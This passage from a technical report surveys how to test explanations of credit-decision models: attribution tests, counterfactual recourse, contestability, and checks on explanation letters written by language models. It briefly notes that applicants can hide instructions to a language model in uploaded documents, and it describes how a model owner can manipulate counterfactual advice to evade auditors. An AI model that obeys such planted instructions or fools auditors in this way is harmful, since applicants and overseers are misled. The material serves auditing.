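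Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the top-ranked inputs from every training and test case, training a new model from scratch each time, and measuring how much accuracy drops. They checked this method on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which only four were informative, using a ranking that put the useless inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the inputs had been removed and only the informative ones were left. On three large image datasets, the basic explanation methods they tried did no better than a random ranking. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine many noisy estimates, clearly beat it.

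Retraining has its own drawbacks. It tests a different model from the one that made the decisions, and if two inputs carry the same information, removing one may change nothing even if the original model relied on it. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the new model can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. Similarly, in credit data, a blank income field could reveal that income was the top-ranked reason for that applicant.

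*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) describes a more basic weakness. Blurring an explanation cannot add information about the model, yet blurred explanations of image classifiers got better results than the originals in 76 of 81 comparisons. Another simple smoothing method did so in 74. The test rewards removing pixels in solid patches because this lowers accuracy more. Blanking a randomly chosen half of each bird photograph left the retrained model with 28% accuracy when the pixels formed one block and 71% when they were scattered.

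Song and colleagues also give a proof that needs only two inputs, so it applies to credit data, which has no patches to blur. Suppose a lender's model relies mainly on postcode, although income is the better predictor of default. An explanation layer that always names income, without examining the model, will score higher than one that correctly names postcode, because removing income reduces the retrained model's accuracy more. The test therefore gives higher scores for naming what best predicts default, but a refused applicant needs to know what the lender's model used.

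### Randomising the model

An explanation that describes a model should change when the model does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests this for saliency maps, which are explanations that highlight the important parts of an image. The paper replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compares the maps before and after. Simple gradients and GradCAM passed the test, but the maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM did not change, however many layers were randomized.

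In a second version of the test, they shuffled the labels on the training data and trained a network to memorise them. The network classified more than 95% of the training images as labelled but did no better than chance on new ones. An explanation that looks the same for this network and a properly trained one can't be describing what the properly trained one learned. They also warned against judging maps by eye, because some still showed the outline of a bird after they randomised several blocks of the network, even though the signs of the scores no longer matched the originals. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures strikingly similar to those from the methods that failed.

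Passing a sanity check is weak evidence that the scores are accurate. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these checks depend on the data and the task, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version. LIME and SHAP calculate their scores from the model's outputs, so they will normally pass too.

The idea is more useful for testing a whole explanation layer. A provider can train its credit model on shuffled repayment records, leave everything else unchanged, and generate letters for the same applicants. If most of the reasons stay the same, they may come from a template, a stored result or an old version of the model. The tester should compare many letters, since the reasons in a few will match by chance.

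### Planting a known rule

Testers can replace the real model with a rule they have written, so that they know the rule, as with the toy lender, and can check whether the explanation method finds it. In a similar test in 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple models to classify book and DVD reviews using at most ten words per review. They therefore knew which words each model had used, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. This result doesn't show whether LIME scored those words correctly.

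Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) made the test more demanding in *XAI-Units*. They built small neural networks by hand, each with one kind of behaviour, and compared the scores with those the design implied. On a plain weighted sum, every method was almost exactly right. Differences appeared when the effect of one input depended on another:

| Method | Weighted sum | One input changes another's weight | One input cancels another | Both conditions required |
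|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (plain linear fit) | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.064 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.355 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.010 |

The figures are average squared errors, so lower is better. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results of LIME and Kernel SHAP to fitting a straight-line model to behaviour that isn't straight. That can't fully explain Kernel SHAP's result, because Lundberg and Lee proved that its fit gives exact Shapley values if it covers every combination of inputs, and Shapley value sampling estimates the same quantity. Much of the gap between 0.355 and 0.010 therefore probably comes from how the software approximates the answer, including how many combinations it tries. A provider that says only that it "uses SHAP" leaves out these details, which can affect accuracy.

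Tests with planted rules also reveal ordinary software faults. One of Lee and colleagues' networks had inputs with no effect on the result, so their scores should have been zero. The method DeepLIFT, run from a popular software library, gave them large scores, with an average error of 62.9. The library was applying a correction at the wrong step, and the error fell to zero once Lee and colleagues fixed this.

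The tester has to decide in advance what the correct scores are, and when inputs interact, those depend on how the tester defines a score. In the toy lender's rule, income is worth 30 points if its score is the gain from changing income alone, and 40 if its score is its Shapley share. A planted rule also tests only the method and its settings, not the explanations of the real model, which may behave in ways that no planted rule covered. And a provider that knows the planted rules in advance can tune the software to them.

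### Repeating the explanation

An applicant who gets two different sets of reasons for the same application has grounds to distrust both. The simplest stability test runs the explanation twice on one case. LIME chooses its altered copies of the case at random, so its results can vary. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) measured this on models that detect network attacks, which also use tables of data. It divided the number of inputs that appeared in both top lists by the number that appeared in either. Two lists of five reasons with three in common would score 0.43. For a neural network, SHAP scored a perfect 1.00 and LIME scored 0.63, which fell to 0.46 under a modified procedure. On two of the four datasets, however, LIME's top lists matched perfectly under the standard procedure.

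In another version of the test, Pereira and colleagues made 20 slightly altered copies of each case and measured how much the scores changed. LIME was generally the most stable method. In one group of accurate models, its scores changed by 0.18 on average, compared with 1.36 for Kernel SHAP. But LIME was the least faithful method. Stability is useful only alongside evidence that the explanation is right, because an explanation layer that writes "insufficient income" on every letter is perfectly stable.

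Feature ablation usually changed little in Pereira and colleagues' tests, but its largest recorded change was 72.6, so the worst cases are worth searching for. Baniecki and Biecek describe attacks that repeatedly nudge an input in whichever direction changes the explanation most, while keeping the model's decision the same. Most were developed on images, and some need no access to the inside of the model. A lender could similarly search for pairs of applicants whose incomes differ by a few euros and who have almost the same score but get different reasons.

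Scores should sometimes change sharply between two similar cases. A model built from decision trees can treat 24 months of employment quite differently from 23, and a faithful explanation will change at the same point. Before recording a failure, the tester should check whether the model's behaviour changed between the two cases.

### Comparing several methods

A tester can also run several methods on one case and see whether they agree, which they often don't. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2024) named this problem and studied it from the practitioner's perspective. Lee and colleagues designed their planted rules partly in response to it.

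Two methods can disagree even when both are correct. For the toy lender's refused applicant, SHAP gives debt −30 with one reference and 0 with another, and both scores are correct because each measures debt's contribution relative to a different reference. Comparing methods is therefore informative only if they use the same reference and treat missing inputs the same way. Even then, agreement is only weak evidence that the scores are accurate, since two methods that fit straight lines can miss the same interaction.

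Baniecki and Biecek report that averaging explanations from several methods makes the result harder to manipulate through small changes to the input, because an attacker usually targets one method. Averaging does not protect against a provider that builds a model specifically to fool LIME and SHAP. An average is also hard to interpret. If SHAP gives income −40 points and LIME gives it −30, the average of −35 is neither the effect of changing income alone nor income's Shapley share.

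### When the measures disagree

Faithfulness measures also conflict. Shanklin and colleagues compare eight of them and group them by what they test. Some test whether the scores predict changes in the output, some test whether altering the inputs named in the explanation changes the output, and others test whether those inputs are enough to reproduce it.

The Wells Fargo example shows that a measure based on disturbing the inputs and one based on reproducing the output can favour different reasons without either being wrong. Suppose a letter has room for one reason. Correcting the heavy credit use removes 4 points of risk and correcting the missed payments removes 3, so "heavy credit use" scores higher on the measure based on disturbing inputs. But heavy credit use adds risk only alongside a short credit history. An applicant whose only problem was heavy credit use would have no added risk,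 while one whose only problem was missed payments would have 3 points, so "missed payments" scores higher on the measure based on reproducing the output.

Recent benchmarks show the same conflict on real data. In *VARSHAP* (2025), a version of Kernel SHAP often ranked first for faithfulness, but the paper's own method ranked first on one of the measures. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports earlier findings that the method ranked highest by one measure is often ranked lowest by another, and recommends using several different measures and publishing the disagreements. A review, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd explanation method for images that beat leading methods on existing measures. The review attributes this result to the unrealistic images that these measures create.

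Even a single measure can produce different results when its procedure changes slightly. In the network-attack study, LIME's average faithfulness for the neural network was 0.28 under the standard procedure and −0.07 under the modified one. The negative value means that inputs with larger scores tended to change the output less. The sign flipped in five of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. SHAP's average for the same neural network barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.62.

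The accuracy of the scores also depends on the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on a housing dataset and on a wine dataset with 11 correlated chemical measurements. The rank correlation between scores and actual effects was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on housing, but only 0.29 and 0.31 on wine. Credit files contain many overlapping measures of the same borrowing history, so a lender should expect results closer to those for wine unless it groups related inputs. A credit model's accuracy is not good evidence that its explanations are accurate, because Pereira and colleagues found little connection between how well a model predicted and how good its explanations were.

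Testers can choose among measures by testing them first. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes counting how often a measure rates the more faithful of two explanations higher. With a planted rule, a tester can make such pairs by scrambling a copy of the correct scores. A measure that rates the correct version higher only half the time is no better than chance.

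### Which tests to combine for credit decisions

For a credit model, the most convincing tests are planted rules and direct changes to real applications, because both let the tester check the scores against something known. The provider should first write down what a score means and which reference it uses. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the approval line, which makes sense for refusal letters, and the tests should use the same reference as the letters.

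The planted rules should run through the whole explanation layer, including the step that turns scores into words. They should cover two factors that matter only together, a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad, and an input that a rule ignores but that closely tracks one it uses. If the provider groups its inputs into ten factors and uses one reference applicant, it has only 1,024 combinations to evaluate, so it can calculate the Shapley values exactly and avoid the sampling errors that probably affected Kernel SHAP in Lee and colleagues' tests.

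The tester should change the named factors on the real model, both one at a time and together, and compare the effects with those of changing randomly chosen factors. Linked inputs, such as age and length of credit history, should be changed as a group. The results should include at least one measure of whether the named factors affect the model's score and one of whether they are enough to explain it. They should also show the worst cases and the results for each group of applicants separately. The tester should then use repeated runs and near-identical applicants to check whether the reasons in the letter stay the same, because this matters more to an applicant than small changes in the scores for each input.

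Randomising the model is worth doing because it takes little effort and checks whether the reasons in the letter depend on the model at all. Remove-and-retrain is a poor use of a lender's time because it tests a new model instead of the one used to refuse the applicant. A second explanation method is most useful for finding cases to examine. If SHAP highlights debt and LIME highlights length of residence for the same applicant, the tester can change each in turn, rerun the model, and see which one affects the score.

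## How can statements of what would have changed the decision be tested?

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a refused applicant's loan being approved, such as paying off a debt. Feature-attribution scores don't provide this information. The Court of Justice suggested a similar kind of explanation in CK's case. A tester can check the explanation by making the change and rerunning the model, even when a language model is explaining its own decision. But the applicant may be unable to make the change, or it may no longer lead to approval by the time they have made it.

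### The smallest change

Let x be the applicant's data, f the model's score and τ the cut-off for approval. A counterfactual explanation is the altered application x* that gets approved with the smallest possible change:

x* = the x′ that minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ τ

The distance d measures the size of the change. In a common version, which Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) describe in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, d adds up the changes to all the inputs after dividing each by how much that input typically varies between people. Most models allow too many altered applications to check them all, so the software usually starts from the applicant's real data and makes small adjustments that reduce this quantity:

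λ(f(x′) − 1)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the predicted probability of the good outcome. The first term shrinks as approval becomes more likely, the second penalises large changes, and λ sets the balance between them. A search like this can stop at a change that works but isn't the smallest.

The toy lender has only eight possible applicants, so the counterfactual explanation can be found without a search. For the refused applicant, it is a stable income, which alone raises the score from 30 to 60. Low debt alone raises it only to 50. SHAP, with the ideal applicant as its reference, attributes 30 of the 70 missing points to debt. A letter that lists debt as a main reason is therefore accurate about the score, but an applicant who pays off the debt and changes nothing else will be refused again.

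Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, called this problem "reasons without recourse" and measured how common it is. They trained credit models on public datasets and listed the four top-ranked inputs for each applicant the models refused, as a US lender might. For a simple model of home-equity borrowers, 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists contained no single input that the applicant could change to get approved.

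Much of this was unavoidable, because only 41.0% of the refused applicants could have gained approval by changing one input. Another 36.8% needed to change two or more together, and the model would have refused the remaining 22.2% whatever they changed. Among the applicants who needed to change only one input, SHAP named a useful one for just over half, and LIME for fewer than a fifth. Leaving out inputs that nobody can change, such as age, helped SHAP only a little.

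### Can this person follow the advice?

A tester should run each altered application through the deployed model, because some methods find the alterations by searching an approximation of that model. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested one method that searches a LIME approximation and found that only 72.8% of its suggestions for a wine-quality dataset worked on the actual model. Another method ran out of time and returned nothing for 9.6% of the cases in a breast-cancer dataset.

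The results should count both kinds of failure. If a search fails mostly on the hardest cases in one group, leaving those cases out makes the advice for that group look easier to follow than it is. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) avoids this by requiring a working counterfactual for every applicant before it compares groups.

The change must also be possible. Cheon and colleagues wrote down rules that hold for everyone. For example, nobody can get younger, have a savings balance without a savings account, or gain five years of credit history without ageing five years. These rules don't cover personal circumstances, so probably fewer than 41.0% of applicants have a usable one-input change. With the toy lender, nobody without a stable income can score above 50, so the lender has no useful advice for an applicant who cannot get a stable income.

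Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations from people who cannot change their result, and alerting developers or regulators instead. A US lender can't withhold its reasons, because Regulation B requires them, but it could add that no change the applicant could make would have led to approval.

Testers should try a range of values as well as the one in the letter. One model refused an applicant who was using 99% of the available credit. It would have approved the same applicant at 66% but not at 55%, although 55% is further from the limit. For another applicant, who earned 4,100 a month, the only change in income that would have led to approval was a drop of at least 581. A letter that gave "monthly income" as the reason would have misled this applicant into thinking that a higher income would help.

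A change can also be possible but unrealistic, because changing one input in real life often changes others. Suppose the toy lender's applicant finds a steady job in another city and moves there. The applicant gains 30 points for income but loses 10 for length of residence, and the lender refuses the new application because it scores only 50. The original advice was correct only if everything else stayed the same. Testers often check realism by measuring how close the altered application is to real ones, which catches odd combinations of inputs but not the effort or side effects of the change. To assess those, the tester has to consider what the applicant would actually do and enter all the likely consequences.

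### Small data changes and similar people

Advice can depend on details missing from the letter. If the refused applicant's length of residence is really short and the toy lender has recorded it wrongly, a stable income would bring the true score to only 50. To find such cases, a tester can make small changes to the other inputs and check whether the advice still works. Artelt and Hammer did this in a 2021 study, which Popoola and Sheppard review, and found that advice to minority groups was more sensitive to small changes in the data. Some newer methods, described in the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), give a range of changes that would work instead of a single one.

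A related test compares the advice that similar people receive. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) matches applicants from different demographic groups who have similar financial merits, and checks whether the explanations they receive are consistent. If a lender tells one of two matched applicants to reduce a debt by €500 and the other by €5,000, the tester should find out why. The model may treat them differently for a legitimate reason, such as one being too young to sign a contract.

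### After the model changes

Lenders retrain their models, and an applicant may need a year or more to follow the advice. The smallest change that would have reversed the decision leaves the applicant only just above the cut-off, so a small update to the model can lead to another refusal. If the toy lender cuts the value of a stable income from 30 points to 25, the applicant who followed the advice scores 55 and is refused. An applicant who had also reduced their debt would score 95 and be approved.

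Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, proved a general version of this trade-off under simplifying assumptions, showing that an update is more likely to invalidate advice that asks for smaller changes. They also trained models on one dataset, generated advice, retrained on newer or corrected data, and checked whether the advice still worked. The share that stopped working ranged from 0% to 100%. On bail records from 1978 and 1980, more than 96% of the advice from a logistic regression failed after retraining, compared with less than 1% of the advice from a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Both models were at least 94% accurate in both years, so high accuracy did not ensure that the advice would last.

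Kostrzewa and Zięba ran a more systematic test on neural networks. They made eight kinds of change, including retraining on a resampled dataset, adding data, and altering the network's design, and tested the same advice against 200 changed versions of each model. These are some of their results for the home-equity credit data:

| Method | Advice that still worked | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|
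| Standard search (Wachter) | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| BetaRCE | 97.8% | 0.920 |
| RNCE | 99.2% | 0.948 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 100.0% | 0.959 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100.0% | 1.367 |

The size of change is an average over the inputs, each measured relative to its usual variation. Nearly half of the standard advice failed, although even the most disruptive kind of update altered only about 5% of the models' predictions on average across the four datasets. The methods whose advice lasted longer required changes about twice as large. The experiment didn't check whether people could make those changes, so some of the longer-lasting advice may be useless.

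A provider's claim that its advice "survives model updates" also means little unless the provider names the updates. On the breast-cancer data, advice from one method survived 94% of small random changes to the network's internal numbers, but only 11% of retrainings from a different random starting point. A lender should test the advice against the kinds of updates it makes, using past versions of its model if it has them.

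Even advice designed to survive model updates can fail when conditions change over time, as *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) shows. If typical incomes rise every year, for example, an income that was enough last year may not be enough now. Counterfactual explanations also often stop working because people act on them, according to *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025). Suppose a lender's advice leads thousands of refused applicants to open a second bank account, which does nothing to help them repay. The retrained model will then no longer treat a second account as a sign of a reliable borrower. A lender could protect applicants by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period, but it would then have to accept some loans that its new model rates as too risky.

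### Advice that only looks fair

Auditors sometimes compare how much applicants from different groups would have to change to get approved. Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest model owner can defeat this check. They trained neural networks so that the advice on what to change looked equally demanding for two groups, but became much easier for the favoured group after a small, fixed alteration to its applicants' data. In one example, the alteration changed a man's recorded age by half a year. The owner could apply it to favoured applicants before generating their advice, while auditors who used the unaltered data would see nothing wrong.

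The trick exploits the step-by-step search: the owner shapes the model so that a search from the real data gets stuck at a distant solution, while a search from the altered data finds a nearby one. On data about crime in US communities, the average change required was 35.7 for mainly Black communities and 35.3 for the others. With the alteration, the figure for the others fell to 1.8. On German credit data, the change required of men, the favoured group, fell by about half. The manipulated models were at most 3.3 percentage points less accurate than the normal ones, and checking how realistic the advice was would not have exposed them.

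Starting the search from a randomly shifted version of the data reduced the twentyfold advantage to 1.2-fold. Using fewer inputs or a smaller model also helped, though the smaller model was less accurate. The attack was designed for a search method the owner knew in advance, and Slack and colleagues didn't test it on decision trees. A tester should therefore run the search from many starting points, keep the smallest change that works, and try a second search method the provider didn't expect. Comparing the data behind the advice with the data behind the decision would also expose the altered age.

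### Trying again or contesting the decision

The tests so far assess counterfactual explanations as advice for the next application, which researchers call recourse. Recourse assumes that the refusal was correct. Two papers from 2026 argue that counterfactual explanations are much less useful to applicants who think the refusal was wrong and want to contest it.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give an example from the German credit data. A decision tree refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344, but would have approved a request for 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't improve anyone's chances, so the model is wrong about at least one of these two almost identical applications, but the example doesn't show which. The mistake could be the hypothetical approval at 1,382, in which case the refusal was correct.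 Freiesleben and colleagues prove more generally that, even when similar people should get the same decision, a nearby counterfactual shows only that there is an error somewhere close to the applicant. They reach similar conclusions about LIME and about Anchors, a method that finds conditions sufficient for the model's decision.

The error may also lie outside the model. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. She would discover the error if the bank told her that a ratio below a certain level would have led to approval, because she would know that hers was already lower. But many other counterfactuals are true, and the bank may not give her this one. The toy lender has the same problem. An applicant with a stable income, high debt and a short residence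 scores 50, and either low debt or a long residence would be enough for approval. If the debt record is wrong but the letter mentions only residence, the applicant has no reason to check the debt.

In another of their examples, the data is correct but the general rule doesn't fit the person. A model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood condition that in his case causes excess iron. A counterfactual about his diet helps only if he or someone advising him knows enough medicine to see why the rule doesn't apply.

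Counterfactuals are most useful for contesting a decision in cases of discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" is strong evidence against an employer. But methods designed for recourse never produce this statement, because they deliberately hold traits such as race and sex fixed, since people can't act on them. Checking each trait separately isn't enough either, because a model might reject a woman of colour who would have been accepted as a white man but not as a white woman or a man of colour. The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of traits. A single counterfactual explanation is therefore unlikely to serve for both contesting and recourse, and a provider should test and report explanations for each purpose separately.

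The best reply to this criticism is that an applicant doesn't need to prove a decision wrong to contest it. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that justifies a review from evidence that justifies overturning the decision, and require only the first. By that standard, the applicant who was refused 1,344 but would have been approved for 1,382 has a good case for asking a person to review the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that nearby errors can be a starting point, but point out that most models have errors somewhere. The reply is convincing for counterfactuals that depend on a forbidden trait or contradict common sense. It is weaker for ordinary ones, because a small change would have led to approval for every applicant just below the cut-off, and a lender can't review them all.

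### What else an applicant would need

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence:

- **Disagreement between equally good models.** The lender trains many models in the same way, varying choices such as the random starting point, and tells the applicant how many would have approved the loan. If 30 out of 100 would have, then at least 30 of the models are wrong about this applicant, whichever answer is right. This doesn't mean that the refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, since the 30 approvals may be the mistakes. It does show that the outcome depended partly on an arbitrary choice of model.
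- **Wrong data.** The lender shows applicants the data it used and lets them try corrected values. If the correction turns a refusal into an approval, the lender can hardly defend the refusal without questioning its own model.
- **Facts the model ignored.** The applicant submits relevant information that the model never considered, such as Yaojun's diagnosis. The lender usually has no model that can weigh it, so a person has to decide.

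They argue that the GDPR may already give people rights to this evidence, though they accept that providing it could be expensive and could expose trade secrets.

Huang and Grote would let applicants choose their own what-if questions, which makes it harder for a lender to select only harmless counterfactuals. The number of questions would need a limit, because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. Applicants may not know what to ask, so Huang and Grote also suggest publishing a short description of the model and its most important inputs, and providing case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge.

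Both papers therefore recommend what-if questions, which are also counterfactuals but differ from those in an ordinary letter mainly in that the applicant chooses them. Showing people their data is probably the best place to start, since it is inexpensive and reveals errors whichever counterfactual the lender picks. A provider can test this before release by planting errors in copies of real applications, such as a repaid debt still listed as owing, and counting how often the letter mentions the incorrect entry, first on its own and then with the applicant's full data attached.

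## How can explanations written by a language model be tested?

The right way to test a language model's explanations depends on what a lender uses the model for. If it turns another model's scores into prose, a tester can compare the prose with the scores. If it makes the decision itself and then explains it, there are no scores to compare with, so the tester has to change details in the loan application and see how the model responds. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and then the tester can also ask whether the answer depends on that reasoning.

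### Rewording another model's scores

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models explain predictions to the people affected. They trained conventional models to predict bad credit risk, staff turnover, failure at school and failure in the bar exam, then calculated SHAP scores for 100 people with unfavourable predictions in each dataset. Each language model received the three inputs with the largest scores, the person's profile, and typical values among successful applicants. It then wrote the person a letter of at most 250 words.

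To mark the letters, Van den Bulck and colleagues checked whether each one stated the inputs' values correctly, whether it had the direction of each influence right, and whether it ranked the inputs correctly. Each check uses the same formula:

Accuracy = correct statements / statements made

If a letter names three inputs, gives a clear direction for two, and gets one of those right, its accuracy on direction is 50%, because the formula counts only directions that are clearly stated. Vague letters can therefore score well, so a tester should also count how many of the top inputs each letter names.

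Marking thousands of letters by hand would be slow, so the researchers had another language model list the claims in each letter without showing it the correct answers. They chose a model from a company whose models had written none of the letters. They checked 100 of its lists by hand, and 94 were completely right.

| Language model | Values correct | Directions correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
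| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 1.4% of directions wrong. Each letter covered three inputs, so up to about four letters in 100 gave at least one reason backwards. The two small models got about a quarter of the directions wrong, and a lender writing thousands of routine letters may well prefer a small, cheap model.

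Most of the mistakes sounded reasonable. In 86% of the direction errors, the letter presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. In the German credit data, for example, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, but GPT-4o mini said every time that it counted against them. Two models also made up problems for students whose top three inputs were all favourable. They told some who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

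These errors affected some groups more than others. In the staff-turnover data, having one to five years of work experience was always favourable, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 letters. More women than men had that much experience, so only 37% of women received a letter that gave the right direction for the most important input, compared with 70% of men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant gaps of this kind.

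Other differences came from the protected characteristic itself. To find them, Van den Bulck and colleagues generated letters with the characteristic shown, hidden, and swapped for another value. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given law school applicants' race, its letters assured 38% of non-white applicants that race or another protected characteristic had played no role, compared with 12% of white applicants. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white cut the 38% to 10%. Letters that included the assurance mentioned less than half as many of the applicant's other details. The assurance may also be untrue, since a model that isn't given race can still use inputs correlated with it.

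Hiding the characteristic removed most of these differences but did not reduce the factual errors, and GPT-4o mini invented more values when the characteristic was hidden. A provider therefore has to check accuracy and equal treatment separately.

### Catching bad letters automatically

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) describes a serious failure in a credit-risk system that used a very small language model, with 2.7 billion parameters, to write explanations. An applicant with an income of $92,000 wanted to borrow $92,000, and the system estimated a 94% chance of default. The size of the loan was by far the largest factor, but the explanation omitted it and attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and business plans. The scores showed that all three had reduced the predicted risk. Pratama and Tseng had limited the prompt to calculated information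 and turned off random variation, which made the text repeatable but did not prevent the errors. This single case doesn't show how often such failures happen.

One recommended approach is to check automatically that every factor in the text was on the list the model received, that the direction given for each factor matches its score, and that the most important factor appears. If the text fails, the system sends a standard template instead. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that tries to correct the text. One component extracts the rank, direction and value of each factor and lists any mismatches with the SHAP table. Another looks up the correct entries and gives feedback for a rewrite. A provider can combine the two approaches by allowing a few rewrites, checking each one, and using the template if errors remain.

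None of these checks reliably catches an invented cause. A SHAP score doesn't show why an input mattered, so when GPT-4o mini explained that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment", it added a reason that the score didn't provide. An explanation containing that sentence could still pass every check if it gave the correct direction of the effect. A tester should therefore list each claim about *why* a factor matters and check where it came from. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) recommends restricted prompts, fixed output formats and a verification step because people often find fluent explanations persuasive even when the model is wrong.

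### When the scores are wrong

A letter can reproduce the scores perfectly and still misinform the applicant. For example, one version of SHAP can give home ownership a large score even though the toy lender's rule doesn't use it. A letter that says "You do not own your home, and this lowered your score" would then have the right value, direction and rank, but it would be false about the lender's rule.

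Pratama and Tseng's system had several weaknesses of this kind before the language model wrote the explanation. The system averaged SHAP and LIME scores, although the input LIME ranked first overall was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. It then gave the language model only four factors, which on average accounted for 72.3% of an applicant's total SHAP scores.

Previous defaults ranked 16th out of 17 inputs, apparently because the lender's own loan grade already reflected them. A letter that left out an applicant's previous default could therefore be accurate about the model but misleading about the decision. The tests of the scores should come first, because the tests of the wording assume the scores are correct.

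### Adding a detail to the application

When a language model makes the decision itself, there is no table of scores to check its explanation against. Testers can instead use an insertion test, in which they add one detail to the input and check whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the detail.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, a model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the tester changes the text to "Jordan *secretly* stayed late", the model answers that Jordan wanted to take the credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer would mention the secrecy, which changed the answer, rather than only describe how reports get finished.

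A model can also fail by mentioning a detail that made no difference. Some earlier tests looked only at details that had changed the answer, so a model that mentioned everything would have passed them. Phi-CCT avoids this by measuring the correlation between influence and mention across many insertions:

Phi-CCT = Corr(influence, mention)

Influence is 1 if the detail changed the answer and 0 if it didn't. Mention is 1 if the explanation refers to the detail and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a tester adds a detail to each of 100 loan applications, with these results:

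| | Explanation mentions the detail | Explanation leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changed | 40 | 10 |
| Decision stayed the same | 10 | 40 |

The correlation between two yes-or-no quantities is the product of the two agreeing cells minus the product of the two disagreeing cells, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals. Here it is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / (50 × 50) = 0.60. A perfectly faithful set of explanations would score 1, while a model that always or never mentions the detail would score 0.

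The result depends on how the tester identifies mentions. Cheah and colleagues searched for forms of the inserted word, so an explanation that said "without telling anyone" instead of "secretly" would have counted as not mentioning it. Phi-CCT also counts a detail as influential only if it changes the decision, so a detail that moves an applicant from a safe approval to a borderline one counts as having no influence.

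A more serious limit for lenders is that the test covers only what the tester adds. A model could report every inserted detail correctly and still misdescribe how it uses income, which was in the application all along. Testers should therefore choose insertions that resemble things in real files, such as a recent change of address or a loan officer's favourable comment. (Applicants can also plant text on purpose, by hiding instructions to the model in the documents they upload.)

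### Predicting what the model will do next

Instead of adding a detail, a tester can ask whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's answers in similar cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* turns this idea into a measure called Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG). A model answers a question about one case and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then sees a similar case and guesses what the first model will say about it, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure compares the accuracy of the two sets of guesses:

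NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, NSG is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, meaning the explanations closed 30% of the gap to perfect prediction. Dividing by the gap matters because a nine-point gain is modest when the predictor starts at 70% but close to the maximum when it starts at 90%. A negative NSG means the predictor did better without the explanations.

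The experiment used 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and 7,000 pairs of cases, with 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets. The datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. In every dataset except the moral dilemmas, the second case in each pair was a real record that differed from the first in at most two details. Using real records avoids the impossible cases that changing inputs can create. Five different models acted as predictors.

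Explanations raised average accuracy for every model, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, giving an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but size made no clear difference among the leading commercial models. The topic mattered more than size, since average NSG was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations gave no detectable help or made predictions worse. A lender should therefore measure NSG on its own applications.

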